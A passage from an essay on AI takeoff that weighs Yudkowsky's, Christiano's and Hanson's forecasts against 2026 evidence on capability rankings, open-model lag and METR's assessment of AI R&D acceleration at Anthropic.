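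Doubling the pace is still far from foom, since an AI that made 20 years of progress in four weeks would be working at 260 times the normal pace. But someone might also see roughly a doubling on the way to foom, so it is hardly evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's, or the reverse. If the chance of seeing it by now was 40% on one view and 50% on the other, seeing it provides only log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.3 bits of evidence for the second view.

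The evidence so far on whether progress is local favors Hanson, because no company has a large lead over the rest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability in October, with Google's best model close behind. On cybersecurity, the best models that anyone can download matched the leading private ones from six or seven months earlier.

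METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This supports Hanson's view that one project's improvements would help others. But in 2008 Hanson also listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together, so a company that keeps its work secret could build up the kind of lead Yudkowsky expected.

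Yudkowsky would gain the most credit over Hanson if one company's AI made years of progress in weeks while its rivals stood still. Hanson would gain credit if several companies kept overtaking each other and their suppliers and customers grew along with them, even very quickly. The dispute with Christiano depends more on the size of the jump than on the number of companies. Christiano would gain if the world economy doubled in four years while AI was still short of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky would gain if superintelligence arrived after a year of fairly ordinary growth. If several companies reached superintelligence together in a sudden leap, Yudkowsky could gain credit over Christiano but lose it to Hanson.
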